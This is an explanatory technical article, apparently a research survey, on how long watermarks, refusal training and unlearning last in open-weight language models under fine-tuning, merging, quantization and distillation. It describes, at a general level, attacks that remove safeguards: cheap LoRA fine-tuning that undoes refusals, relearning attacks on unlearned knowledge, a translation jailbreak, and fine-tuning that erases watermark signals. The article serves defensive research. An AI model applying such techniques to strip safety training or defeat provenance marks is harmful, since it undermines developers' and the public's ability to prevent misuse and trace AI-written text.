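# Do watermarks, refusals and unlearning survive fine-tuning of open-weight models?

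## Open weights and what it means for a property to last

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. Separate code then draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, billions of numbers that training sets. The weights start out random. The model predicts the next token throughout a huge body of text, and after each batch an optimiser adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Each round of adjustments is a training *step*.

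An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. Developers keep the weights of some other models on their own servers and sell access.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. If OpenAI stopped offering the file, every existing copy would still work.

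Safeguards outside the model don't last either. A company that serves a model can filter its inputs and outputs and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the filters out. Any behavior or restriction that a developer wants to last in an open-weight model therefore has to be in the weights and survive the changes other people make to them.

Developers have published little on whether it does. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten language-model families released in 2025, the most downloaded one from each of ten organisations. Six mentioned some selection of training data for safety. Only gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone trains it further for harmful ends. None mentioned training meant to resist tampering, or any method for tracing where a model came from. (A missing mention does not prove that a company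 did nothing, as the authors point out.)

### What a downloader can do to the weights

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It is *adversarial* if the aim is to remove a property of the model, and *benign* otherwise, as when a law firm fine-tunes a general model on its contracts. Both kinds work the same way, and benign fine-tuning can damage a property by accident.

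Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs less because it freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains only an addition to it, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. In an early demonstration, Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

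Users also edit models with little or no training. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the research literature and the popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It found three common kinds of edit besides fine-tuning: *quantization* (storing each weight with fewer digits, so the model fits on a smaller machine), *pruning* (setting some weights to zero) and *merging* (blending the weights of two or more related models).

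*Distillation* leaves the original weights unchanged and trains another model, the *student*, to imitate the outputs of the original, the *teacher*. The student can train on text the teacher has written, learning to give each token of that text a higher probability. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can instead learn to match the whole distribution over next tokens. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can use either method. The student may differ from the teacher in size and design, so a property of the teacher can reach it only through the teacher's outputs.

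### Watermark, refusal and unlearning

A *weight watermark* is a statistical signal in the model's ordinary text that someone with a secret key can detect. A teacher who suspects that an open model wrote a pupil's essay could run the essay through the detector without seeing the pupil's computer. Most watermarks for commercial chatbots sit in the code that draws the next token. They are useless for open models because, as Gloaguen and colleagues note, anyone who holds the model can draw tokens straight from its probabilities and skip the watermark. A weight watermark therefore has to change the probabilities themselves.

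*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests. For example, if someone asks a chat assistant to write a message impersonating a neighbour's bank to get her password, the assistant refuses.

*Unlearning* is an attempt to remove knowledge or an ability from a finished model. After successful unlearning, the model could still help a student with cell division but would do no better than guessing on specialist questions about altering dangerous viruses.

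A refusing model usually still has the knowledge it withholds. An unlearned model is supposed to have lost it, but its answers alone cannot show whether it has. Knowledge is *suppressed* if it is still in the weights but the model does not show it, and *absent* if the model never learned it or training has erased it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define this distinction precisely. Let $Z$ be the model's internal state while it processes a question, and $Y$ the correct answer. The information is suppressed if the model's own output does badly but another decoder does better from the same $Z$. It is absent from $Z$ if no decoder can beat a guess based on how often each answer occurs, which means that the mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is zero. Even absence in this strict sense does not by itself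 limit how fast further training can restore the knowledge.

### One definition for all three

Researchers on watermarks write of durability or robustness, researchers on safeguards of tamper resistance. One definition of *persistence* covers them: a property persists against a class of modifications if no modification within the attack budget makes its test fail while the model stays useful. In symbols, let $\theta$ be the released weights, $M$ the class of modifications, $B$ the budget, $T$ a test that returns 1 when the property is present, $U$ a measure of general ability and $\delta$ the loss of ability that still counts as useful. The property persists if, for every $m$ in $M$ that costs at most $B$,

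$$T(m(\theta)) = 1 \quad \text{or} \quad U(m(\theta)) < U(\theta) - \delta.$$

Claims of persistence cannot be compared unless each specifies $M$, $B$, $T$ and $\delta$. Because of the words "for every", a single removal that takes little effort and does little other damage to the model refutes a claim, while failed attempts, however many, only make it more credible. Establishing it outright takes a proof.

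The usefulness condition applies to both defenders and attackers. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a defender could get perfect resistance by overwriting the model with noise, so the released model must be good to begin with. An attacker can also ruin a model's general abilities and mistake the result for a success. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solely for maximum harmfulness, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 59% to 18%. They therefore count an attack only if the model loses at most a tenth of its original MMLU-Pro score. This limit is a convention, and attacks reached higher harmfulness when they relaxed it to a fifth.

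Three published definitions take this form. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) defines the first, for watermarks, as a game of the kind used in cryptography. A challenger draws a secret key and uses it to produce a watermarked version of some original content (here, a model's weights). The adversary receives only the watermarked version and returns an altered one. The adversary wins if the detector no longer finds the watermark and the altered version is within a fixed quality loss of the *original*, which the adversary has never seen. The watermark is unremovable if every efficient adversary wins with only negligible probability. Christ, Gunn and colleagues prove that their watermark is unremovable under assumptions about what the adversary knows.

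For safeguards, Rosati and colleagues count steps. They fix an attack protocol $\mathcal{A}$, meaning which weights the attacker trains, with which optimiser and which step sizes, and a dataset of the behaviour that the attacker wants. The *loss* $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts that dataset. The hitting time is the first step at which the expected loss drops to a target $\epsilon$:

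$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \inf\{t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}.$$

The number of steps needed is infinite if the attack never succeeds. A safeguard persists against a family of attacks at budget $B$ if the fastest attack needs more than $B$ steps.

Gloaguen and colleagues use *durability* to mean that a watermark survives quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning by ordinary users, and they do not consider an adversary.

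| | Removability game | Hitting time | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifications | Anything an efficient algorithm can compute from the watermarked weights | A named family of fine-tuning attacks | The edits that users commonly make |
| Budget | Polynomial running time | Number of steps | The usual settings of each method |
| Test | Detector with the secret key | Loss on the unwanted behaviour is still above the target | Detector with the secret key |
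| Usefulness | Bounded distance from the original | An optional limit on lost ability | Implicit, since users want a working model |

Durability is in practice the mildest demand of the three. A watermark that ordinary fine-tuning removes won't survive a deliberate attack, and even one that lasts through ordinary fine-tuning may still fail under attack. Because the hitting time is a number, it can be used to compare how much longer one safeguard lasts than another. But it counts only training steps, so if an attacker first modifies the weights in a way that takes little compute and speeds up the training, the compute used for that modification needs to be reported separately.

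### How researchers score the tests

A watermark detector gives a text a score and flags the text if the score is above some threshold. The *true-positive rate* is the share of watermarked texts that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of other texts that it flags by mistake. A detector that flags everything has a perfect true-positive rate, so researchers fix the false-positive rate first and then report the true-positive rate. If scores on ordinary text follow the standard bell curve, a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. A school that checks 10,000 essays by honest pupils at this threshold will wrongly flag about a hundred of them. As someone modifies the model, the true-positive rate falls, and once it equals the false-positive rate, the detector cannot tell the model's text from anyone else's.

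For refusals the simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that the model does not turn down. It misleads badly. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, looked into a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for a *jailbreak* (a prompt written to get around refusal training) that merely translated the request into Scots Gaelic. When they tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their StrongREJECT score has a second language model grade each answer on whether it refuses (0 or 1) and on how specific and how convincing it is (each from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1):

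$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

On StrongREJECT, a refusal scores 0, as does an answer that complies but has no substance. An answer rated 4 out of 5 for specificity and 5 out of 5 for convincingness scores 0.875. Compared with human grades on 1,361 answers, searching for stock refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. A high score after an attack means little without the score before it, since Hossain and colleagues measured 0.64 for Mistral-7B-Instruct before any tampering.

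Tests of unlearning mostly rely on *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover information that precedes, borders on or forms part of dangerous knowledge, without asking for dangerous instructions, so the score is a proxy for that knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Before unlearning, the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on the biology part, WMDP-Bio.

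In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that a model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore also use a subset of 868 questions that excludes those three other models could answer from the options alone, and a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The first inference is safer for a model that nobody has altered, because a score of 25% after unlearning could mean that the knowledge is either absent or suppressed. Researchers therefore repeat the test after a *relearning attack*, which is fine-tuning that tries to bring the knowledge back.

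### The order of moves and the cost of starting over

The budget in the definition is the attacker's. As Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Few Steps Further*, the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker then studies the released weights and chooses the data, optimiser, step size and number of steps. The defender cannot solve this by training longer, because the attacker can always add steps afterwards. Showing that a property survives 500 steps therefore doesn't show that it would survive more. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a rule of thumb from older work on attacks against image classifiers and other models, that hardly any realistic attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

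Published claims have suffered accordingly. Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, write Casper and colleagues, whereas in tests by other teams the best defences have held for around several hundred steps. (A step can take in a batch of several examples, so the two figures are not quite in the same unit.)

Watermarks leave the defender slightly better placed than refusals or unlearning do, because the owner keeps the watermark's key secret after release and the attacker has to work without it. Refusals and unlearning depend entirely on the weights, which the attacker holds, and the attacker can check at every step whether the model still refuses or still lacks the knowledge.

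No property can hold against an attacker with unlimited resources, who could train a comparable model from scratch instead of removing anything. Both the theoretical and the experimental work accept this from the start. Christ and colleagues restrict their proof to adversaries who know too little about good text to build such a model themselves. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the computing that the original training took. A property can therefore last only in the sense that removing it takes substantial resources, up to the amount needed to obtain a comparable model without it. That amount may be well below what the developer used for training, for instance if another open model of similar quality is already available without the watermark or the refusals.

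Attacks in experiments so far have used far less compute than training from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, then attacked them by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of specialist biology, about 1/1,800 as many. The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors and was longer than any they found in earlier work on language models of at least a billion parameters. Casper and colleagues doubt that resistance to even thousands of fine-tuning steps is a meaningful barrier to misuse, because an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think practical defences can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

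## A text watermark trained into the weights

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known text watermark. It changes the *logits*, the raw scores for every token in a model's vocabulary, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Raising a token's logit by 1 therefore makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to tokens whose logits stay the same.

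Before each new token, the sampling code feeds a secret key and the preceding token or tokens into a pseudorandom function, which selects a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary. These tokens are the *green list* for that position, and the rest are red. The code adds a constant $\delta$ to every green logit and then draws a token as usual. If $\gamma = 0.25$, $\delta = 1$ and the green tokens at some position start with a quarter of the probability, the boost raises their share to $0.25e/(0.25e + 0.75)$, or about 48%. The boost changes almost nothing where only one continuation makes sense. After "the United States of", a model writes "America" whether that token is green or red.

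Readers are unlikely to notice the watermark, because the list of green tokens changes at each position. Someone with the key can rebuild each list and count the green tokens in the text without the model or the prompt.

Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the code that adds the boost, so the developer has to make the weights produce the boosted logits on their own.

### How much text the detector needs

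In ordinary text of $T$ tokens, about $\gamma T$ are green by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}$. If the detector counts $Z$ green tokens, its score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance:

$$z = \frac{Z - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Let $p$ be the share of green tokens in watermarked text, so that $Z$ is about $pT$. Solving for the length $N$ at which a typical watermarked text reaches a given score gives

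$$N = \frac{z^2\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}{(p-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$ and $z = 4$, a score that ordinary text exceeds about once in 30,000 cases, the numerator is 3. If 45% of the tokens are green, the detector needs $3/0.2^2 = 75$ tokens. If only 30% are green, the excess over chance is a quarter as large, and the detector needs $3/0.05^2 = 1{,}200$ tokens, sixteen times as many.

Fine-tuning weakens the watermark gradually by lowering the green share, and longer text can partly make up for the loss. If each token were green or red independently of the others, then at a green share of 30% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would catch about 9% of 64-token texts, 26% of 200-token texts and 94% of 1,200-token texts. A school essay may well be 1,200 tokens long, but a product review rarely is.

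### Training the model on watermarked output

Gu, Li and colleagues found the first widely used way into the weights in 2023, in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. They distilled the watermark, using the original model together with the watermarking code as the teacher. They trained some students on the teacher's text and others to match its probabilities, by minimising a loss that Gloaguen and colleagues write as

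$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_w(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})),\; p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $p_{\theta_0}$ is the original model, $f_w$ applies the green-list boost and $p_\theta$ is the student. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. After training, the student generates green tokens more often than the original model does, with any ordinary sampler, and the owner can keep using the original detector.

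The student learns the rule imperfectly. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (*OpenMarkX*, 2025) watermarked Llama-3-8B with $\delta = 1$ and compared teacher and student by AUC. This is the probability that the detector scores a random watermarked text above a random unwatermarked one, so 0.5 is guessing. The teacher reached 0.99 and the student 0.84. When the green list depended on two tokens of context instead of one, a student reached only 0.54, even with the boost doubled. This is unsurprising, since each context has its own arbitrary list and the student has no pattern to generalise from.

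Xue and colleagues therefore developed OpenMark, which lets the rule adapt to the student. A small neural network selects which tokens to favour and trains alongside the student, so that the pattern becomes one the student can learn. The owner keeps the small network for detection. In 200-token texts from Llama-3-8B, at a false-positive rate of 1%, OpenMark's detector caught 92%, against 83% for a distilled green list. The text was also more fluent by the usual measure, *perplexity*, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily. OpenMark's perplexity was 4.2, against 4.9 for the distilled green list and 3.6 without a watermark.

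### Adding a matrix to the output layer

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, skip the retraining and edit the model's last layer. This layer is a matrix $U$, the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the model's internal state $h_t$ at position $t$ to give the logits $Uh_t$. If the developer publishes $U + \Delta W$ instead of $U$, the logits become

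$$(U + \Delta W)h_t = Uh_t + \Delta W h_t,$$

and the second term serves as the watermark's boost. A matrix cannot compute a pseudorandom function of the preceding tokens, so OpenStamp has a fixed stock of green lists (254 in the main experiments) and lets the internal state choose among them. The added matrix is a product, $\Delta W = GSP$, which acts on $h_t$ from right to left.

First, $P$ moves the internal state into a space where passages of similar meaning lie close together. Bakshi and colleagues trained it on 1.5 million internal states, each paired with a vector that a separate model produced to represent the meaning of the same text. Next, $S$ turns the result into 254 weights, one for each green list. To build $S$, they sorted the projected states into clusters and fitted a linear map that gives a state a weight near 1 for its own cluster and near 0 for the others. The fit is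 approximate, and several lists are usually active at once. Finally, $G$ has one column for each list, with $\delta$ in the rows of the green tokens and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying $G$ by the 254 weights gives the boost for each token.

The choice of list depends on meaning, so a paraphrase tends to map to the same lists as the original. After another model paraphrased the output of a watermarked Llama-2-7B, the detector still identified 91% of the texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 76% without $P$.

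The detector compares two models. For each token it asks how much likelier the token is under the watermarked model than under the original, and it averages the logarithms:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{wm}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\mathrm{orig}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

This *log-likelihood ratio* gets more evidence from each token than counting does, because it accounts for all the active lists and how much each boost mattered. In one comparison, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected every watermarked text, while counting tokens from the strongest list detected 51%.

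The extra power has drawbacks. The detector has to run the model, and its scores on unwatermarked text don't follow a known distribution that would give the false-positive rate. Those scores depend on who or what wrote the text, so the developer has to set the threshold on sample texts and hope that they resemble the ones the detector will be used on. The developer must also keep the original $U$ private, since anyone who had both versions could subtract one from the other and recover $\Delta W$. That rules out OpenStamp for any model whose original weights are already public. The watermark also raised perplexity by 15% to 48% on four further models, although accuracy on three standard benchmarks did not measurably change on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

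A watermark can also sit deeper in the network. GaussMark, which Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari introduced in 2025, adds random noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a chosen block of weights. The noise is the key. To test a text $y$, the owner computes the gradient of its log-probability under the original model, meaning the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text likelier, and checks how well this direction lines up with the noise:

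$$\psi(y,\xi) = \frac{\langle \xi, \nabla \log p(y)\rangle}{\sigma\,\lVert\nabla \log p(y)\rVert}.$$

For text written without the key, $\psi$ follows the standard bell curve exactly, so GaussMark, unlike OpenStamp, has a guaranteed false-positive rate. But noise strong enough to detect reliably also makes the model's writing worse. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts from weak noise and then trains the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for text with a high $\psi$ and penalising it for drifting from good human writing or from a stronger model. On Llama-2-7B this raised detection in 200-token news texts from 71% to 98% at a false-positive rate of 1%, with perplexity practically unchanged.

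### What ordinary edits do to the signal

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They put several watermarks into Llama-2-7B and modified each model in the ways users commonly do. For each version, they tested 100 news-article continuations of 200 tokens each, at a false-positive rate of 5%. They also tested the watermark of Christ and colleagues, which adds noise to a bias in the output layer.

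Quantization and pruning did little harm. The distilled green-list watermark stayed at 98% or more when the model's weights were stored in 4 bits and when half of the weights were set to zero. Both methods are meant to preserve the model's outputs, and the watermark is part of those outputs. Bakshi and colleagues likewise found almost no loss from quantization for OpenStamp and three other watermarks.

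Merging weakened the watermark more. When Gloaguen and colleagues merged the watermarked model in equal parts with the unwatermarked original, detection of the distilled watermark fell from 99% to 50%. It fell to 17% when the original made up 70% of the merge. This is a severe test, because users who merge descendants of a watermarked release usually have no unwatermarked original to blend in.

No watermark in the comparison withstood full fine-tuning on general web text. The detector caught 35% of texts from the model with the distilled green list and 48% from the GaussMark model after 500 steps, and 22% and 29% after 2,500. With 100 texts, the margin of error on the 35% figure is about nine points either way. With LoRA, which changes the model less, the detector caught 76% of texts from the green-list model after 500 steps and 52% after 2,500.

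The training data matters as much as the number of steps. After 2,500 steps of training on mathematics problems, detection in news text was 99% with LoRA and 55% with full fine-tuning. Detection was lower still when the model wrote about mathematics. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that a watermark fades fastest in the domain the user trains on.

OpenStamp shows the same pattern. Bakshi and colleagues trained their watermarked Llama-2-7B with LoRA for one pass through Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. The detector still caught every sample of news text at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it caught only 70% of answers to instructions. A developer who tests only on news would therefore think the watermark had survived, while most users of the fine-tuned model would be giving it instructions.

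Bakshi and colleagues also simulated an attacker who trains on web text to remove the watermark. Every watermark they tested weakened over 2,500 LoRA steps, or about 60 million tokens, but OpenStamp's weakened less than the other three. They also tried resetting the output layer to random values and retraining it alone on 800 million tokens. This removed the watermark, but perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the watermarked model. The attack therefore fails the usefulness condition, because the model is no longer fluent.

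MarkTune remains easier to detect after fine-tuning than GaussMark and the distilled green list because its detection rate starts higher. Zhao and colleagues applied up to 1,500 LoRA steps on web text and found that MarkTune's detection rate fell no faster than those of the other two watermarks.

### Training against the damage

A developer who knows how users will modify a model can try to make the watermark withstand those changes. The simplest way is to train on more watermarked text. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green-list watermark into GPT-2, a small, old model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detection rate was 91% instead of 66%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. When they trained the model from scratch on watermarked targets, the detection rate was 96%. The gain was smaller when the fine-tuning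 data was general web text, with 84% detection instead of 73%. Distilling a modern model on this scale would be expensive.

OpenMark includes a more targeted defence. Xue and colleagues first looked for the cause of the fading. They fine-tuned a watermarked Llama-3-8B on three kinds of text. Watermarked text preserved the signal, ordinary text wore it down, and text made to favour red tokens also cut detection sharply. They concluded that the red tokens in a user's data do the damage. Their training objective therefore contains a penalty,

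$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anti}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anti}}\!\left(\theta - \alpha\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anti}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anti}}(\theta)\rVert}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anti}}$ measures how badly the model predicts red-heavy text. The second term is the same loss after one step of length $\alpha$ in the direction that improves it fastest. A small difference means that such a step gains little, so that a user's training should wear the watermark away more slowly.

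A text watermark trained into the weights survives fine-tuning for a while. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector caught 43% of OpenMark's texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and at most 22% for the earlier watermarks. After 1,500 steps, the figures were 17% and 8%. OpenMark's detection rate was roughly double that of the earlier watermarks at both points, but the user can reduce it to the same low level by training longer.

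Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, prepare the model for merging. At every step of distillation they draw a random weight $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 and blend the student $\theta$ with the unwatermarked original $\theta_0$,

$$\theta_M = \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0.$$

They compute the distillation loss on the blended weights $\theta_M$ but update only $\theta$, so the student learns a watermark that is still detectable after blending.

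With two other watermarks distilled into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, blending the watermarked model equally with the original cut detection from almost 90% to 7% and 2%. With merge training, detection after the same blends was 88% and 87%. Scharff and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which a user fine-tunes one copy of the watermarked green-list model on mathematics and another on German, then merges the two. In German text from the merged model, detection was 70% with merge training and 22% without, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

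The benefit of merge training did not carry over to fine-tuning itself. Before any merging, the German fine-tune reduced detection in English text from 98% to 34% for the merge-trained model and from 99% to 35% for the ordinary one. In German text, detection was 17% for the merge-trained model and 14% for the ordinary one. The training had simulated moving the weights along a straight line back to the original weights, but a user's fine-tuning moves them in a different direction.

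### Why fine-tuning wears the watermark away

In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2027) offer a formula for the loss of watermark evidence. They put the OpenStamp watermark into Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and measured how often it was detected in 64-token texts. Before modification, the detection rate was 94.8% for Llama and 85.4% for Mistral. After 8-bit quantization or pruning of 30% of the weights, rates for both models were between 85.6% and 94.8%. After 500 LoRA steps on web text, they fell to 28.8% for Llama and 11.6% for Mistral. The fine-tuned models predicted reference text slightly better than before, so by the paper's measure they had lost no quality.

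The LoRA training left the output layer frozen, so $\Delta W$ was unchanged and an owner who inspected it would have found the watermark intact. But the earlier layers had learned to pass different internal states to the output layer, and the generated text had lost most of the watermark signal.

To see how, fix one position in a text. Let $q$ be the released model's probabilities for the next token, $d(v)$ the watermark's boost to the logit of token $v$, and $r(v)$ the change that a later modification makes to that logit. The evidence in a token is its log-likelihood ratio, which differs from $d(v)$ only by a constant. Shekhar and colleagues prove that the modification changes the expected evidence by

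$$\mathrm{Cov}_q(d, r) + \varepsilon, \qquad |\varepsilon| \le \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathrm{osc}(d)\,\mathrm{osc}(r)^2,$$

where $\mathrm{osc}$ is the gap between the largest and smallest value over the vocabulary. The covariance is negative when the modification tends to lower the logits of tokens that the watermark favours. It is near zero when the changes have nothing to do with the watermark, however large they are.

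Suppose a watermark uses a single green list, whose tokens have a boost of 1 and hold 47.5% of the probability, and fine-tuning lowers their logits by 0.2. The covariance is $-1 \times 0.2 \times 0.475 \times 0.525$, or about $-0.050$. Computed directly, the green tokens' probability falls to 42.6%, a loss of 0.049. If fine-tuning had instead raised the logits of legal vocabulary, split between green and red in about the same proportion as the other tokens, the evidence for the watermark would hardly have changed.

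LoRA reduced the watermark evidence by 0.211 units per token on Llama and 0.167 on Mistral, close to the 0.216 and 0.182 that the covariance predicted. Pruning and quantization each reduced it by no more than about 0.01 units per token on either model, even though pruning changed Llama's logits nearly as much as LoRA did. The average gap between the largest and smallest logit change on Llama was 7.9 for pruning and 10.4 for LoRA. Over 64 tokens, LoRA's reduction on Llama adds up to 13.5 units, while the detector's threshold was 4.6.

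Fine-tuning can remove the watermark even when the user has never heard of it. In standard training, the optimiser lowers a token's logit wherever the model predicts that token more often than it occurs. A watermarked model gives green tokens more probability than they have in ordinary writing, so training on ordinary text corrects the watermark as a prediction error. This agrees with what Xue and colleagues saw with red tokens. Rounding and pruning do not push the model in any particular direction.

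The theorem is more useful for explaining the damage than for bounding it. For Llama after LoRA, the error term averaged 0.046, while the proved bound on it averaged 91. Shekhar and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the share of watermarked texts that the detector will miss after a given modification. In all eight cases they tested, including the two unmodified models, this bound was 100%, which no detector could exceed.

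### How far text length explains the differences

Detection rates from different papers can look contradictory, and the length of the test texts is an obvious suspect.

| Study | Watermark and model | Tokens per text | False-positive rate | Before | Fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Distilled green list, Llama-2-7B | 200 | 5% | 99% | 500 LoRA steps, web text | 76% |
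| Gloaguen and colleagues | Distilled green list, Llama-2-7B | 200 | 5% | 99% | 500 full steps, web text | 35% |
| Xue and colleagues | OpenMark, Llama-3-8B | 200 | 1% | 92% | 300 steps, mathematics | 43% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | OpenStamp, Llama-2-7B | 200 | 1% | 100% | One LoRA pass, instructions | 100% on news, 70% on instructions |
| Shekhar and colleagues | OpenStamp, Llama-2-7B | 64 | At most 1% | 95% | 500 LoRA steps, web text | 29% |
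| Shekhar and colleagues | OpenStamp, Mistral-7B | 64 | At most 1% | 85% | 500 LoRA steps, web text | 12% |

Text length probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of OpenStamp results before fine-tuning. The watermark had the same strength in both papers, but detection on Mistral was 100% with 200 tokens and 85% with 64. Length matters more when the signal is weak, as in the earlier calculation for a green share of 30%.

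A heavier attack does not explain the low rates in the last two rows. Shekhar and colleagues trained on about 2 million tokens, while Bakshi and colleagues, in their own test on web text, trained on about 12 million in the first 500 steps and also let LoRA change the output layer.

The threshold probably explains part of it. Shekhar and colleagues add up the evidence over the whole text and flag the text if the sum reaches $\log 100$, about 4.6. This guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 1% on the original model's text, and in practice the detector flagged none of 500 such texts for either model. After fine-tuning, the scores still separated watermarked text from the original model's text well, with an AUC of 0.975 for Llama and 0.930 for Mistral. A threshold set on sample texts, as in Bakshi and colleagues' tests, could be lower and catch more watermarked text. With the fixed threshold,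 longer text helps only if the average evidence per token stays above zero after fine-tuning, because below zero, additional tokens lower the sum on average.

Detection rates still differ between studies when the texts are the same length. Gloaguen and colleagues and Xue and colleagues each fine-tuned a model with a distilled green-list watermark on the same mathematics dataset, then tested 200-token texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. Gloaguen and colleagues detected the watermark in 75% of texts after 500 full fine-tuning steps, while Xue and colleagues detected it in 48% after 300 steps. They used different base models and training settings, so a detection rate measured on one model poorly predicts the rate on another.

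### Marking rules in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover this duty. The marking must be robust only as far as technically feasible, and the Act does not specify how much fine-tuning a mark must withstand. California's AI Transparency Act, as signed in 2024, applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users and requires hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. Providers who license such a system to others must contractually require the licensees to preserve its ability to add the marks.

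## A watermark with a proof that it cannot be removed

The distilled green list, OpenMark and OpenStamp all fade under fine-tuning, and nobody has proved how much effort it takes, at minimum, to remove them. Christ and colleagues designed a watermark and proved that an attacker who knows little enough about the original model can remove it only by changing the model far more than the developer did when adding the watermark.

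### Secret noise in the output biases

In some models, the output layer adds a constant, the token's *bias*, to each token's logit, whatever the text so far. The biases for a vocabulary of $n$ tokens form a vector $w^*$. To watermark the model, the developer draws a vector $\Delta$ of $n$ independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon$, releases the model with biases $w_{\mathrm{wat}} = w^* + \Delta$, and keeps $\Delta$ as the secret key.

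A token with a noise value of 0.5 becomes about 1.65 times as likely, relative to a token with no noise, at every position in every text. To test a text, the owner averages the noise values of its distinct tokens, so a text cannot score high by repeating one favoured word. In other people's text the positive and negative values roughly cancel, but the watermarked model's text contains more tokens with positive values.

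An owner who can inspect a suspect model's biases $z$ has a more direct test, an inner product:

$$(z - w^*)\cdot\Delta \;\ge\; \tau\varepsilon^2 n.$$

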